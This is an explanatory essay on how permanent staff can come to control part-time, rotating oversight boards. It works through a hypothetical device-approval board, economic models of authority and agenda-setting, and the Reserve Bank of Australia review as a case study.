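# Staff capture of oversight and evaluation boards with rotating members

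## What it means for staff to capture a rotating board

Governments, assemblies and companies often use boards to oversee others. Board members serve limited terms, usually part-time, while the employees who prepare the board's work stay on. Staff capture means that, over a long period, these employees have come to make the decisions that the members formally make.

Five parties matter in staff capture. The members make the board's decisions and are appointed, elected or drawn by lot. One member, the chair, runs the meetings and normally signs for the board. The staff are the board's employees, and if they form a separate office, it is called a secretariat. The appointing authority is the government, assembly or company that chooses the members. The overseen party is the organisation whose conduct or product the board judges. Rotation is the regular replacement of members because their terms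 end and the rules bar or limit reappointment.

### One decision, from file to signature

An imaginary medical device board has seven members, who each serve a single three-year term and meet two days a month. A company wants to sell a new infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, and submits 3,000 pages. A staff engineer reads them, asks the company for two more tests and decides against asking for a third. She then writes a twelve-page briefing paper, which sets out the facts, the issues and usually the options for members before they meet. She thinks a fault in the pump's alarm is minor, so she lists two options, approval and approval with a warning label, and leaves out refusal.

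The chair and the head of staff settle the agenda by phone and put the pump sixth of nine items. Members get the papers on Thursday and meet on Tuesday. Two of them have read the briefing paper closely, but none has opened the file. After twenty-five minutes they vote seven to zero for the label. The engineer drafts the reasons, and the chair changes two sentences and signs.

Before the vote, the engineer had decided which tests were run, which facts went into the twelve pages and which options were named. Nobody broke a rule or lied, and the label may well have been the right answer. Whether this was capture depends on what the seven would have done if they had seen the alarm data, and an outsider cannot tell that from the vote.

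### Why members leave and staff stay

The case for rotation is that a member who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the appointing authority, and a short term leaves less time to grow close to the overseen party. Rotation also spreads power among groups that distrust each other. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024) describes an example from the United Nations, where the president of the General Assembly serves one year without renewal and the post normally passes around five regional groups. Nationals of the five permanent members of the Security Council cannot hold it, because those states would then have too much power. The presidency of the Security Council changes every calendar month.

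According to Tavadian, permanent staff were introduced mainly to centralise work that national offices were doing inconsistently. At the Vienna telegraph conference of 1868, the Swiss delegate pointed out that administrations were charging different rates on the same traffic, each in good faith, because some followed one conference's tariff and some another's, and an office with doubts had nobody to ask. He proposed a permanent body to collect, process and distribute the information. Tavadian treats the loss of institutional memory between conferences as a secondary motive. States held more than three hundred diplomatic conferences between 1826 and 1907, and the host usually supplied the secretariat, so its knowledge stayed behind when the next conference met elsewhere.

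That is a modest clerical job, and also a description of the place through which every fact passes.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In a company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In this account, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she refrains when he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because she might choose something worse.

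So the seven members held formal authority over the pump, and the engineer probably held real authority over the part of the decision that concerned the alarm. Different people can hold real authority over different questions, and the same members who approved the pump without debate may argue for an hour over a fee increase that they understand well.

Members also lose real authority without open conflict. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will "despite resistance", but the engineer met no resistance. An observer looking for cases where staff overrode members' objections would find none on a board whose members no longer had any.

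### The counterfactual test

Staff have captured a board when its decisions persistently follow the staff's preferences in cases where its members, with the same facts and enough time, would have decided otherwise.

"These members" means the board's actual members, not an ideal panel of experts. If the government appointed seven people who care little about alarms, a lenient decision on alarms is their own. "The same facts" covers everything the staff knew or could easily have found out, including the third test that the engineer did not request. Otherwise staff could avoid a finding of capture by never collecting inconvenient facts. The definition requires persistence because one misleading briefing paper is an error, while fifty that mislead in the same direction can count as capture.

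Agreement between members and staff proves little about capture, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two boards each decide 200 cases and follow the staff's recommendation in 190. On the first board, members who had read every file in full would have reached the staff's answer in 188 of those 190 cases. On the second, they would have done so in only 150, and the other 40 decisions all lean towards leniency on alarms, which the staff prefer. Both boards agree with their staff 95 per cent of the time, but only the second is captured. Nobody observes the figures of 188 and 150, and a board can at best estimate them, for instance by having some members work through a sample of files from the beginning.

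The test can miss capture when the staff have shaped the member's own judgement. Members learn from the staff what a normal case looks like, and after two years a member's considered view may simply be the staff's view. She would then decide as they do even with the whole file and a free week, so the test would not detect capture. An alternative is to ask what she would have decided on the values she arrived with, but boards want members to learn on the job, and it is hard to see how anyone could cleanly separate that learning from absorbing the staff's views.

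### Delegation

No part-time board can decide everything. Suppose the device board tells its staff to clear routine label changes themselves and report every quarter. Some of the staff's decisions will differ from those the members would have made, perhaps regularly. That would count as capture under a literal reading of the test.

It is delegation, provided that the members know roughly how the staff decide these cases, would still hand them over knowing it, and can take them back. The choice that counts is then the members' choice to hand over labels, and informed members would have made the same one. Capture begins where they would not have handed the matter over, or never realised that they had. (Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" more narrowly, for a transfer of formal authority that the superior cannot overrule. A board's ordinary delegation is the revocable kind.)

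The power to take a decision back may exist only on paper. Bradford, Gadinis and Linos (2018), in *Unintended Agency Problems*, trace how this happens in international organisations. States founding an organisation worry mostly about each other, so they require everyone's consent for every important decision. When they want to rein in a secretariat or a court years later, the same rule makes it almost impossible to assemble the votes. The argument applies only partly to a board of seven individuals, who lack a state's ministries and institutional memory. It still suggests asking of any delegation how many votes it takes to end it, and who would put that vote on the agenda.

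### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is control of an oversight body by the party it oversees, and that party gains from it. Under staff capture, the overseen party may gain or lose, depending on what the staff want. If the engineer had been stricter than the members and had steered them for years towards refusing pumps they would have approved on a full reading, the manufacturers would have lost.

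The two can also occur together. Suppose the engineer hopes to work for the pump maker one day, or can get test data only from that company, and her briefing papers become less critical as a result. The members see the same twelve pages and cast the same vote. This is regulatory capture that works through the staff. A second counterfactual distinguishes it from plain staff capture, which is whether the engineer's recommendation would change if the company had no influence on her. If it would, the company is in control and is acting through her, and if it wouldn't, the preference was her own.

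The remedy depends on whether staff follow their own preferences or favour the company. Members with more time and their own access to the file can correct an engineer who follows her own taste. They can also correct one who leans towards the company if the file is sound, but more reading achieves little when the company produced every number in it. Weber thought private business was the one interest whose expert knowledge exceeded the officials' own, because a firm loses money when it gets facts wrong and an official generally does not. If he was right, staff who overawe the board's members may themselves know less than the company the board oversees.

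### Three hard cases

Staff can draft every briefing paper and decision without capturing the board, provided the members agree with the drafts on reflection. But members may be reflecting only on what staff selected. If the engineer chose twelve pages for them and left out the alarm data, their agreement is little evidence of what they would have concluded from that data, however hard they thought about the pages.

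In the next case, the staff are right and the members would have erred. Whether this is capture depends on why the members would have erred. If they lacked a fact and the staff supplied it, the staff gave advice, and informed members would have agreed with the outcome. But if the members weigh risks badly, they might have erred even with the full file and plenty of time. If the staff regularly prevent such errors by leaving out the option the members would have chosen, that is capture by the definition, even though it may have saved a patient's life.

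The test for capture identifies who controls the board's decisions, whether or not they use that control wisely. It therefore counts staff control as capture even when the result is good, which some readers will find perverse. But the appointing authority picked the members for their judgement and can replace them if it turns out poor. It did not pick the engineer for hers, may not know that it is relying on her, and will have no warning when she is wrong. This is an argument for openness more than for letting the members err, since staff who think a choice dangerous can write that down next to the choice.

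Law clerks reverse the arrangement on a rotating board, since the staff rotate and the decision-maker stays. A judge may sit for thirty years and hire a young lawyer each autumn to research cases and draft opinions. The clerk may write nearly every word the judge signs, but the judge has seen hundreds of similar cases, remembers how the last ones ended, and will still be there after the clerk leaves. Drafting alone does not make this capture, and if a clerk slips a private view into one opinion, it is a lapse that later clerks don't continue. It could become capture if the judge stopped reading the drafts and the clerks all leaned the same way, perhaps because one professor recommended them all. The opinions would then keep the same slant even as the clerks changed.

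### Weber and Michels on officials who stay

The idea that permanent officials prevail over their nominal masters is about a century old. The German sociologist Max Weber set it out in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021). Under normal conditions, he wrote, the position of a fully developed bureaucracy is "overtowering", and its political master faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. Officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber's example was Frederick the Great, whose decrees to abolish serfdom failed because officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas.

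This claim does not depend on rotation. Weber applied it to parliaments and elected presidents, but also to hereditary monarchs, who serve for life. He even thought an absolute monarch was weaker against his officials than a constitutional king, because the constitutional king hears public criticism while the absolute monarch learns only what his officials tell him. By that reasoning, having a source of information besides the officials matters more than length of time in office.

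Robert Michels argues, on evidence from socialist parties and trade unions, that organisations in general tend towards oligarchy. His argument appears in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), a reprinted extract from *Political Parties*, published in English in 1915. As a union grows, its business becomes too complicated for the members to follow. They hand it to salaried officials and make do with summary reports, and their control over their leaders becomes "purely fictitious". Michels holds that a leader's power comes mainly from the members being unable to do without him.

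Weber would have disputed that last step. He observed that if being indispensable were enough to give people power, slaves would have held it wherever an economy ran on slave labour. His objection holds for boards too. A board that can't function for a week without its staff may still overrule them whenever it likes, if it can find out what it needs to know.

Michels mentions rotation as a practice that unions gave up. Many unions in the early English labour movement appointed delegates in turn or by lot, but they could no longer leave the choice to chance once the duties came to require knowledge and skill in speaking. His oligarchs are leaders who gain their hold over ordinary members by staying in office. He does not describe leaders who rotate while their employees remain, so his claim applies to rotating boards only by analogy, with board members in the place of the rank and file and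 staff in the place of the officials.

Weber came closer in a less familiar passage. He listed short terms, rotation and selection by lot among the ways small groups avoid being dominated by trained specialists and by people with long experience and command of official secrets. A board that rotates its members but keeps its staff applies this remedy only to the members. Weber wrote that where permanent technical officials work alongside shifting heads, actual power normally tends to fall to the officials, who do the real work. His example was the rector of a German university, whom the professors elected for a year and who had little influence compared with the permanent administrators. He thought that, very exceptional cases aside, only a president with a long term, on the American model, could have made the university's self-government real.

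This observation comes from a man who knew German universities well, but he did not compare shorter terms with longer ones to support it. The rector also ran the university as a sideline to his own work, so we can't tell from this example whether he lost his authority because his term was short or because he had too little time for the job.

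## The gap in knowledge and time between members and staff

The argument that staff will come to control a rotating board has four premises:

1. Members know less than the staff about the cases they decide.
2. Rotation keeps it that way, because members leave about when they have learned the work.
3. Members who know too little defer to people who know more.
4. The staff want something different from what informed members would want.

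Weber's university rector, who has a one-year term and his own work to do, meets the first three conditions. The conclusion also requires the last. Without it, members defer to staff who make the same choices the members would have made, so there is no capture under the counterfactual test.

### Do members know less?

The appointing authority can choose experts as members, but even an expert needs time to read the file. Suppose one member of the device board is a professor of anaesthesia who has used infusion pumps for twenty-five years. She knows far more than the staff engineer about what happens on a ward when an alarm fails. But she hasn't read the company's 3,000 pages, and she doesn't know that the engineer considered a third test and dropped it. Because she knows where to look, she would learn more from an hour with the file than a layman would.

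At two minutes a page, the file takes 100 hours to read, or twelve and a half working days. A member who gives the board 20 days a year would spend most of them reading about one pump, which was one of nine items on a single agenda. A member with thirty years on the board would have just as many pages to read.

The members could divide the files among themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority, a group of superiors who all want the same thing is informed as soon as one of them is. But each superior gets only a share of the benefit from her own reading, so she is tempted to leave it to the others. Adding superiors can reduce the total supervision if every further hour is somewhat harder than the last, but it helps if each can do a little easily and almost nothing beyond that. Seven members who are each assigned a chapter may therefore master a file that none of them would open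 if everyone were responsible for all of it.

Staff can also keep members ignorant. Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, thought that officials naturally prefer a poorly informed parliament, except where its ignorance harms their own interests, and that they fight its attempts to gain expert knowledge through its own investigations.

### Does rotation keep the gap open?

Members of rotating boards usually also work part-time, which may contribute more than rotation to the gap in experience between them and the staff. In an invented example, the device board's members serve staggered three-year terms, so they have served 1.5 years on average. At 20 days a year, that is 30 days of experience. The staff have served ten years on average at 220 days a year, or 2,200 days. An employee therefore has about 73 times as much experience of the board's work as a member. Part-time work accounts for a factor of 11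 (220 days a year against 20), and shorter tenure accounts for a factor of about 6.7 (ten years against 1.5).

| Members' terms | Average member's experience | Staff experience as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 20 days a year | 30 days | 73 |
| Six years, 20 days a year | 60 days | 37 |
| Three years, 110 days a year | 165 days | 13 |
| Three years, 220 days a year | 330 days | 6.7 |

Doubling the term and doubling the days per year have the same effect on a member's total working time. But a longer term alone can't close the gap, because at 20 days a year a member would need 110 years to match the average employee's total. The days per year can rise elevenfold before the member is working full-time.

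These ratios overstate the difference in knowledge, since the hundredth label change teaches an employee very little. Old experience also becomes less useful. If only the last two years count, as they might in a field that changes as quickly as AI, the employee's useful total falls to 440 days and the average member's to about 27. The ratio drops to 16.5, and the difference in tenure accounts for a factor of only 1.5. On such a board, adding working days would narrow the gap far more than lengthening terms.

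In some historical cases, lasting longer seems to have mattered by itself. Weber wrote that councils of elders, which at first only advised a ruler, often usurped actual power because they endured while rulers changed, and he named the Roman Senate and the Venetian Council as examples. But the members of these councils were notables with their own wealth and standing, which a staff engineer lacks.

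Tenure matters more on a board that treats its earlier decisions as precedent. Suppose the device board decides 40 cases a year. After ten years it has made 400 decisions. The average member took part in 60 of them, or 15 per cent, while an employee who was there from the start worked on all 400. After twenty years the board has made 800 decisions, but members' terms are no longer than before, so the average member has still taken part in only 60, or 7.5 per cent.

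This lets the engineer answer a member who wants to refuse the pump by saying that the board approved two similar alarms eight years ago, before any present member arrived. The member doesn't know how those alarms differed or whether anyone had doubts at the time. If the engineer drafted the two decisions, the board is now following her old opinion as its own rule. Critics of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, have made much the same complaint about its staff.

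Precedent also restrains staff. Where the board publishes its reasons, a new member or a company's lawyer can search them in minutes and check the engineer's draft against them. Without published decisions, the members would have to rely on her account of what the board used to do. Precedent probably favours staff most where the old decisions are confidential, or so numerous that picking the relevant ones takes judgement.

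### Do members who know less defer?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that someone who knew nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Both the superior and the subordinate put effort into learning about the projects. The superior learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the subordinate does the same with probability e.

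If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. If members are the superior and staff the subordinate, staff decide a share (1−E)e of all cases, where E is the probability that members are informed and e the probability that staff are.

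Suppose the staff are informed in 90 per cent of cases (e = 0.9). If members are informed in 60 per cent of cases, the staff decide 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. If members are informed in only 20 per cent, the staff decide 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. The staff's share doubles even though their own knowledge and the rules stay the same.

Members become less informed when they have too much to supervise or when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only once it is finished. A board that gets its papers on Thursday and votes on Tuesday is in a similar position.

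Experimental evidence suggests that people are less willing to give up control than this account implies. *The Lure of Authority* (2012) reports an experiment in which participants often kept authority even when they would have earned more by delegating it, and those in control put in more effort than their material interest called for. Board members with the same attachment to power would read more than the model predicts. But a member who follows the briefing paper wouldn't notice giving up any authority, because she still votes and the chair still signs. The extra effort is therefore better evidence against deference than the reluctance to delegate is.

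Members who know little can also refuse to approve. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the possible projects would harm the superior, and the subordinate can prove what he knows, the superior can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. The device board could refuse every pump until the staff document that its alarm cannot fail silently. Members would need to know which danger to ask about and be willing to say no, which is much less work than reading the file.

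Members can also resist staff capture by hearing from more than one expert. Weber described rulers who were turning into dilettantes and protected themselves by gathering specialists into a council, keeping "one expert in check by others". Each responsible expert submitted a written position, and the others responded. The procedure was cumbersome, and Weber thought such councils disappeared once rulers cared more about unified leadership than about thorough preparation. It also requires experts who disagree, and a small staff under one head may not include them.

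### Do staff want something different?

Staff may share the board's aims. An engineer who joins a device regulator probably cares about safe devices, and the members probably do too. Weber thought officials had a common interest in keeping their bureaucracy running, but also that it would work for anyone who gained control of it. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on as if nothing had happened.

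Aghion and Tirole represent shared aims by a number, α, which in the simplest version of their model is the probability that both sides prefer the same project. The share of cases in which staff impose a choice that informed members would have rejected is then (1−E)e(1−α). For the board whose staff decide 72 per cent of cases, this share is 3.6 per cent if α is 0.95 and 36 per cent if α is 0.5. If staff decide only half as many cases but α is 0.5, the share is 18 per cent, five times as high as when they decide 72 per cent and α is 0.95.

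Members in the model supervise less when α is high, because they have less to gain from supervising. Unread files may therefore be a sign of justified trust. But a new board member, unlike members in the model, does not know α. To estimate it, she would have to read the files and find cases in which she and the staff disagree.

### Why closer supervision can backfire

In the same model, a subordinate looks for good projects partly because he may get to choose one. When his superior is informed more often, she more often overrules him or doesn't need his help, so he has less reason to search. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with the monitoring of theft or tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checks improve behaviour. By that distinction, a board can audit its engineer's expenses without discouraging her work, but she may put less effort into her analysis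 if the board redoes all of it.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the staff's chance of being informed falls in proportion to the share of cases that members leave open. When members are informed in 20 per cent of cases, that chance is 0.9, so staff decide 72 per cent of cases and nobody knows enough to act in 8 per cent. With closer supervision, members are informed in 60 per cent of cases and the staff's chance falls to 0.45. Staff then decide only 18 per cent of cases, but the share in which nobody knows enough to act rises to 22 per cent.

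Members get the outcome they would have chosen when they are informed or when informed staff happen to agree with them. With α at 0.9, this happens in about 85 per cent of cases under light supervision and 76 per cent under close supervision, so close supervision leaves members worse off. With α at 0.5, the figures are 56 and 69 per cent, so close supervision leaves them better off. The break-even α is about 0.74, before counting the members' own time.

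It is unclear how far this applies to a salaried engineer. She has to test the pump whether or not anyone reads her report, and she may work more carefully for a reader who will notice mistakes. But many subordinates in *The Lure of Authority* put in too little effort even when more effort would have earned them more. If board staff behave the same way, they may lose more initiative than one would expect from their interests alone.

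The risk of being overruled also affects what staff pass on. In the model, a subordinate helps his superior investigate only if he expects to gain more from her being informed than from getting his own way. In the simplest version, this requires α to be greater than e. Staff who are informed nine times in ten therefore volunteer help only if their aims agree with the members' more than nine times in ten. This means that well-informed staff gain from sharing what they know only if their aims are unusually close to the board's.

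### What biased advice leaves out

Members may know that the engineer is lenient and discount her advice accordingly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this situation as an informed sender reporting to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

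Suppose the alarm fault's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the engineer knows it. The members want the strictness of their response to equal the severity, while she always wants it to be 10 points lower. If the members believed her figures, she would report a fault of 60 as 50. Once they expect this, they add 10 points, so she reports 40, and soon they can't infer the severity from an exact figure.

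A rougher report can still be honest. Suppose she says only whether the severity is below or above 70. Members respond with the midpoint of the range she reports, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". When the severity is 60, she wants a response of 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so she truthfully says "below". The line falls at 70 because at that severity she wants a response of 60, which is equally far from both. With a difference of 10 points, she can credibly report at most two intervals.

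She could report five intervals if she wanted only 2 points less than the members, but they would learn nothing from her report if the gap were 25 points or more. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that reports can be more informative when preferences are more similar. In this example the intervals are also widest at the harmless end of the scale, so a lenient engineer tells the members less when she calls a fault minor than when she calls one serious.

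These results assume that staff can say anything and that members cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. An engineer who has to attach test data is closer to the second case. Fear of being caught may not help much if the penalty is light. In the Kartik (2003) model, described in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, falsifying some reports carries a penalty, but as that penalty shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to the one with no penalty.

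Members who correctly discount what staff tell them lose detail, but their decisions don't lean towards leniency. In the example, they respond to "below 70" with the right strictness on average, too strict for some faults and too lenient for others, so this isn't staff capture. But if the members don't know that the engineer is lenient, they believe her when she reports a fault of 60 as 50, and she gets exactly the decision she wanted. Rotation regularly brings in members who have had no chance to learn that she is lenient. On a staggered board, their older colleagues can warn them if they have found out themselves.

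## Control of the agenda, the briefing and the draft

Staff who know more than the members still need a way to use that knowledge to influence decisions. On most boards, ordinary office work gives them one, because someone has to open the mail, summarise the files, list the options, draft the text and keep the minutes.

### From the inbox to the minutes

When a company's file reaches the device board, the staff can treat a design change as a routine label change and clear it themselves, or judge the file incomplete and return it. If the rules leave both judgements to the staff, neither choice breaks a rule, and the case never appears in the members' papers. A company whose file is returned will probably complain to the chair, but nobody complains about a change that staff cleared too easily, because the patients who might object don't know about it. To notice such changes, members would need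 a register of everything that arrived and what happened to it, and one of them would have to check a few cleared cases from it every quarter.

When a case does reach the board, the staff choose which true statements to make about it. Suppose the pump's alarm failed in three of 1,000 test runs, and all three were among the twelve runs with a low battery. The engineer can write that the alarm failed in 0.3 per cent of runs, or in a quarter of the low-battery runs. A member who reads only the first figure has no reason to think about batteries. To learn about the battery problem, she would have to open the test report or ask which result the engineer found most worrying.

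A missing option is easier to spot than a missing fact. Any member can ask what would happen if the board refused the pump, even without having read the file. Getting a useful answer is harder, because the staff have to work out what refusal would mean for hospitals with worn-out pumps. If that takes a month, the member has to persuade her colleagues to postpone the vote when most of them would like to finish the agenda.

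The wording of the question can change the result even if the facts and options stay the same. Suppose three members are satisfied with a pump's alarm and four are unsure. If the chair reads out a question asking whether anyone sees a reason to refuse, the four say no and the pump passes. If the question is whether the company has shown that the alarm is safe, they also say no, but the pump fails. The board's rules should specify who has the burden of proof. A member could notice that the question had shifted that burden by comparing it with the rule, but few would think to do so for the sixth item of nine.

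The board approves its minutes from memory a month after the meeting. If two members had doubts about the alarm, the secretary can accurately write that members discussed the alarm data and leave out the doubts. A member who wants her doubt on record has to notice the omission and ask for a correction. If her term ends before then, next year's members will read only that the board discussed the alarm and approved the pump.

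Someone has to make these choices, and most staff presumably make them honestly. Any twelve-page summary of 3,000 pages leaves out nearly all of the material.

### The power to write the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power comes just from writing the proposal. They considered local budget referendums, in which an official such as a school superintendent proposes a sum and the voters can only accept or reject it. Whoever writes the proposal is the agenda setter. If the voters reject it, they get the status quo, which is whatever the law then prescribes, such as last year's budget or none.

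Suppose, for example, that the strictness of the device board's alarm standard is measured on a line, with today's standard at 0. The staff, who this time are stricter than the members, want 10. The seven members want 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the median member wants 4. Each member prefers the outcome closer to her ideal and votes yes if she is indifferent. A proposal needs four votes to pass.

Suppose the members can only accept or reject the staff's proposal, and the staff propose 8. The median member would be 4 points from her ideal either way, so she votes yes. The three members who want a stricter standard than she does also vote yes, and the proposal passes by four votes to three. A proposal of 9 would get only three votes, so 8 is the most the staff can obtain. If members could propose amendments, one of them would propose 4, which would pass because no other point on the line can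 beat it in a straight vote.

The worse the status quo is for the members, the more the staff can get from them. In this example the staff obtain twice the median member's ideal minus the status quo, up to the 10 they want, whenever the status quo is below 4:

| Status quo | Result if members can only accept or reject | Result if members can amend |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
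| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 if staff can keep the matter off the agenda, otherwise 4 |

When the standard stands at 7, the staff prefer it to any replacement a majority would accept, so they propose nothing. Members with the right to amend would lower it to 4 if the matter came up, but they cannot use that right until it does.

A status quo of −2 could arise if today's standard expired at the end of the year and an older, weaker one came back into force. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that expiry dates can strengthen officials, although people often recommend them as a check. Congress was then considering a law to review federal programmes every five years as if they started from zero. Romer and Rosenthal argued that if most legislators wanted to keep a programme, the threat of a zero budget could strengthen the agency that wrote the proposal.

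In this model, members know where the status quo and the proposal lie, the setter knows what every member wants, and there is a single vote with no bargaining. The staff's gain from 4 to 8 therefore doesn't depend on members' ignorance, and seven experts who had read every page would still end up at 8. A run of such results is staff capture if the members were free to propose 4 and would have done so with more time. If the rules forbid amendments, the staff are instead using a formal power that whoever wrote the rules gave them.

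Members' ignorance adds to the setter's power. Suppose the status quo is 0 and the median member wants 4, but members believe from the briefing paper that refusal would leave them at −2. They would then accept 10, which is 6 points from what the median member wants, when refusal would have left her only 4 points away. In Romer and Rosenthal's original model, a majority never ends up worse off than under the status quo, but a misinformed majority can.

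Although most boards may amend proposals freely, their members can still face something close to a take-it-or-leave-it vote. An amendment needs a text and some estimate of its effects, and a member who thinks of an alternative at the meeting has neither. Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 paper doesn't establish how closely real boards fit the model. It proposes a test on school districts in Oregon, where the budget that a district could levy without a vote depended on a base from 1916, but reports no results. Romer and Rosenthal also saw an advantage in a controlled agenda, which always produces a decision, while open competition between proposals can cycle without reaching one.

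### A single recommendation at the Reserve Bank of Australia

The central bank board that set Australia's interest rates until 2025 usually received one recommendation per meeting. Its nine members were the Governor, who chaired it, the Deputy Governor, the head of the Treasury and six external members. The Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, appointed the external members for terms of up to five years, with no limit on reappointment. In 2022 the Treasurer asked three outside experts to review the Bank, and the RBA Review's report, *An RBA fit for the future* (2023), describes in detail how the board worked.

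External members spent a day or two a month on board work. The board met eleven times a year, for a little under four hours each time. About two weeks before a meeting, the Governor and Deputy Governor met the policy staff. A week later, the executives and senior staff discussed the draft papers and the policy choice. The external members generally did not attend these discussions and had little access to anyone below the rank of Assistant Governor. They received the papers and the recommendation on a Friday and made their decision the following Tuesday.

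The Governor and Deputy Governor sat on the board and also ran the staff. The case is therefore about full-time insiders and part-time outsiders, and only partly matches a board whose employees have no vote.

The panel read board papers and minutes, consulted current and former members and staff, and commissioned papers from outside experts. It found that the board had not gone against the executive's recommendation in at least a decade, including from 2016 to 2019, when inflation kept falling short of the board's target. In those years the board papers mostly described the data and the outlook, and rarely set out alternative policies with their benefits and drawbacks. One paper in mid-2017 presented both sides and included an independent assessment by an overseas expert, but the panel saw little sign that the board seriously revisited the question over the next two years.

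An unbroken record of agreement doesn't by itself show capture. The agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model never loses a vote because he knows what the members will accept, and the Bank's executives may also have limited their recommendations to what they expected the board to approve. The board decided by broad agreement and recorded no individual votes, so the record would not show that a member had argued and lost. The economic results don't settle the question either, since many other central banks undershot their inflation targets in the same years.

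The panel's findings about the Bank's pandemic measures are more telling. In March 2020 the board adopted a yield target, a promise to buy enough government bonds to keep the interest rate on three-year bonds at about 0.25 per cent. In 2019 the executive had given the board a paper on what to do if the ordinary interest rate could go no lower, but it didn't mention a yield target. The written papers of 2020 didn't explain the change and included little discussion of the fact that no other country had ever had to end such a target.

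The staff had written fuller papers on the design and risks of the target. The Bank did not give them to the board because it thought they were more technical than the decision required. Any secretariat could defend a twelve-page briefing paper in the same way, and would often be right. The RBA Review panel disagreed with the Bank because it thought people who set monetary policy should have the time, expertise and support to read such papers.

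By mid-2021 some senior staff had told the Governor that the Bank should give up the yield target, but nobody told the board. In October the executive stopped defending the target without consulting the board. The panel concluded that a board fully aware of the staff's concerns "may have reached an earlier view" that it should end or adjust the scheme. This nearly meets the counterfactual test, although the panel said only "may". It also complicates the idea of staff capture, because the views that never reached the board were those of staff, and the Governor did not pass them on.

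At the start of the pandemic, keeping the status quo would also have been very harmful, and no member had time to write a rival plan. The panel gave the Bank considerable credit for acting fast in March. It was more critical of November 2020, when the board had more time but approved a bond-buying programme, initially of 100 billion dollars, without a sufficiently detailed analysis of costs, benefits and financial risks.

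The panel said that the members had neither received that analysis nor asked for it, and it made the same complaint about other decisions. Because they had not asked for it, the members were partly responsible. Members praised the quality of the papers they received, and some described their role as giving an informed second opinion, or a "pub test" of how the public would take a decision. If they knew how the executive reached its recommendations and were content to follow them, they were delegating. But that delegation can't have covered the staff's doubts about the yield target, since the members did not know about them.

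### What changed in 2025

The panel wanted the papers to set out alternatives, with their costs, benefits and risks, and to include the staff's arguments against the main recommendation. It still wanted the Bank to make recommendations. The executive had sometimes given the board options without one, for instance in May 2022, but the panel thought executives should always have a view and be ready to argue for it.

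Members have less control when they choose from a list of options than when they can amend a proposal. If the device board's staff offer alarm standards of 7, 8 and 9, the best the median member can do is 7. How much control members have depends largely on whether they can have an option of their own worked out before the vote.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's new Monetary Policy Board took over on 1 March 2025, with nine seats of the same kinds as before. According to the bank's progress report of December 2025, the board meets eight times a year instead of eleven, and its meetings are longer. Members meet staff experts before each meeting, and their papers include alternative paths for interest rates and a summary of staff discussions about them. The board, rather than the Governor, now issues the statement after each meeting, and it publishes how many members voted each way, without names.

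The panel had also suggested that external members spend about a day a week on the work and have a small secretariat reporting directly to them. The Bank considers the recommendation on access to staff met. It lists two measures, more contact with its existing staff and more chances to ask them for analysis, but not a separate secretariat.

The Bank welcomed the review and reports that it and the government have addressed 41 of the 51 recommendations. The 41 include three that the government rejected or altered. The Bank also believes clearer objectives have sharpened the board's discussions, though it expects the full benefits to take time. This is a self-assessment, and the panel had compared the Bank's earlier reviews of its own policies to "grading one's own exam".

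Some changes were visible from outside by 2026. The old code of conduct barred external members from speaking publicly about monetary policy. In September 2026 an external member, Ross, spoke at the University of Melbourne about how likely wages and prices were to drive each other upwards (*A Wage-price Spiral*, 2026). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Meeting of the Reserve Bank Board* (2026) for May list nine members and ten staff, one of whom attended for a single item. One of the members, Renée Fry-McKibbin, had served on the review panel. According to ActionForex's market commentary, *RBA Minutes and Other Commentary*, the June minutes recorded that members differed on how stretched the economy was.

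When the minutes record disagreement, not every member is repeating the briefing paper. But outsiders can't count how often the board departs from the executive's recommendations, because only the board paper would show which side of a six to three vote the executive was on. The panel had proposed publishing board papers after five years, but the board has committed to seven, so the papers for its first meetings are due in 2032.

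### Is drafting deciding?

Board members settle many decisions by voting, and whoever writes up the result only records it. Many members would say this of their decisions in general. If the device board approves a fee of 4,000 dollars, it makes no difference who types the letter. Members can also correct a draft, as the chair did when she changed two sentences in the pump decision.

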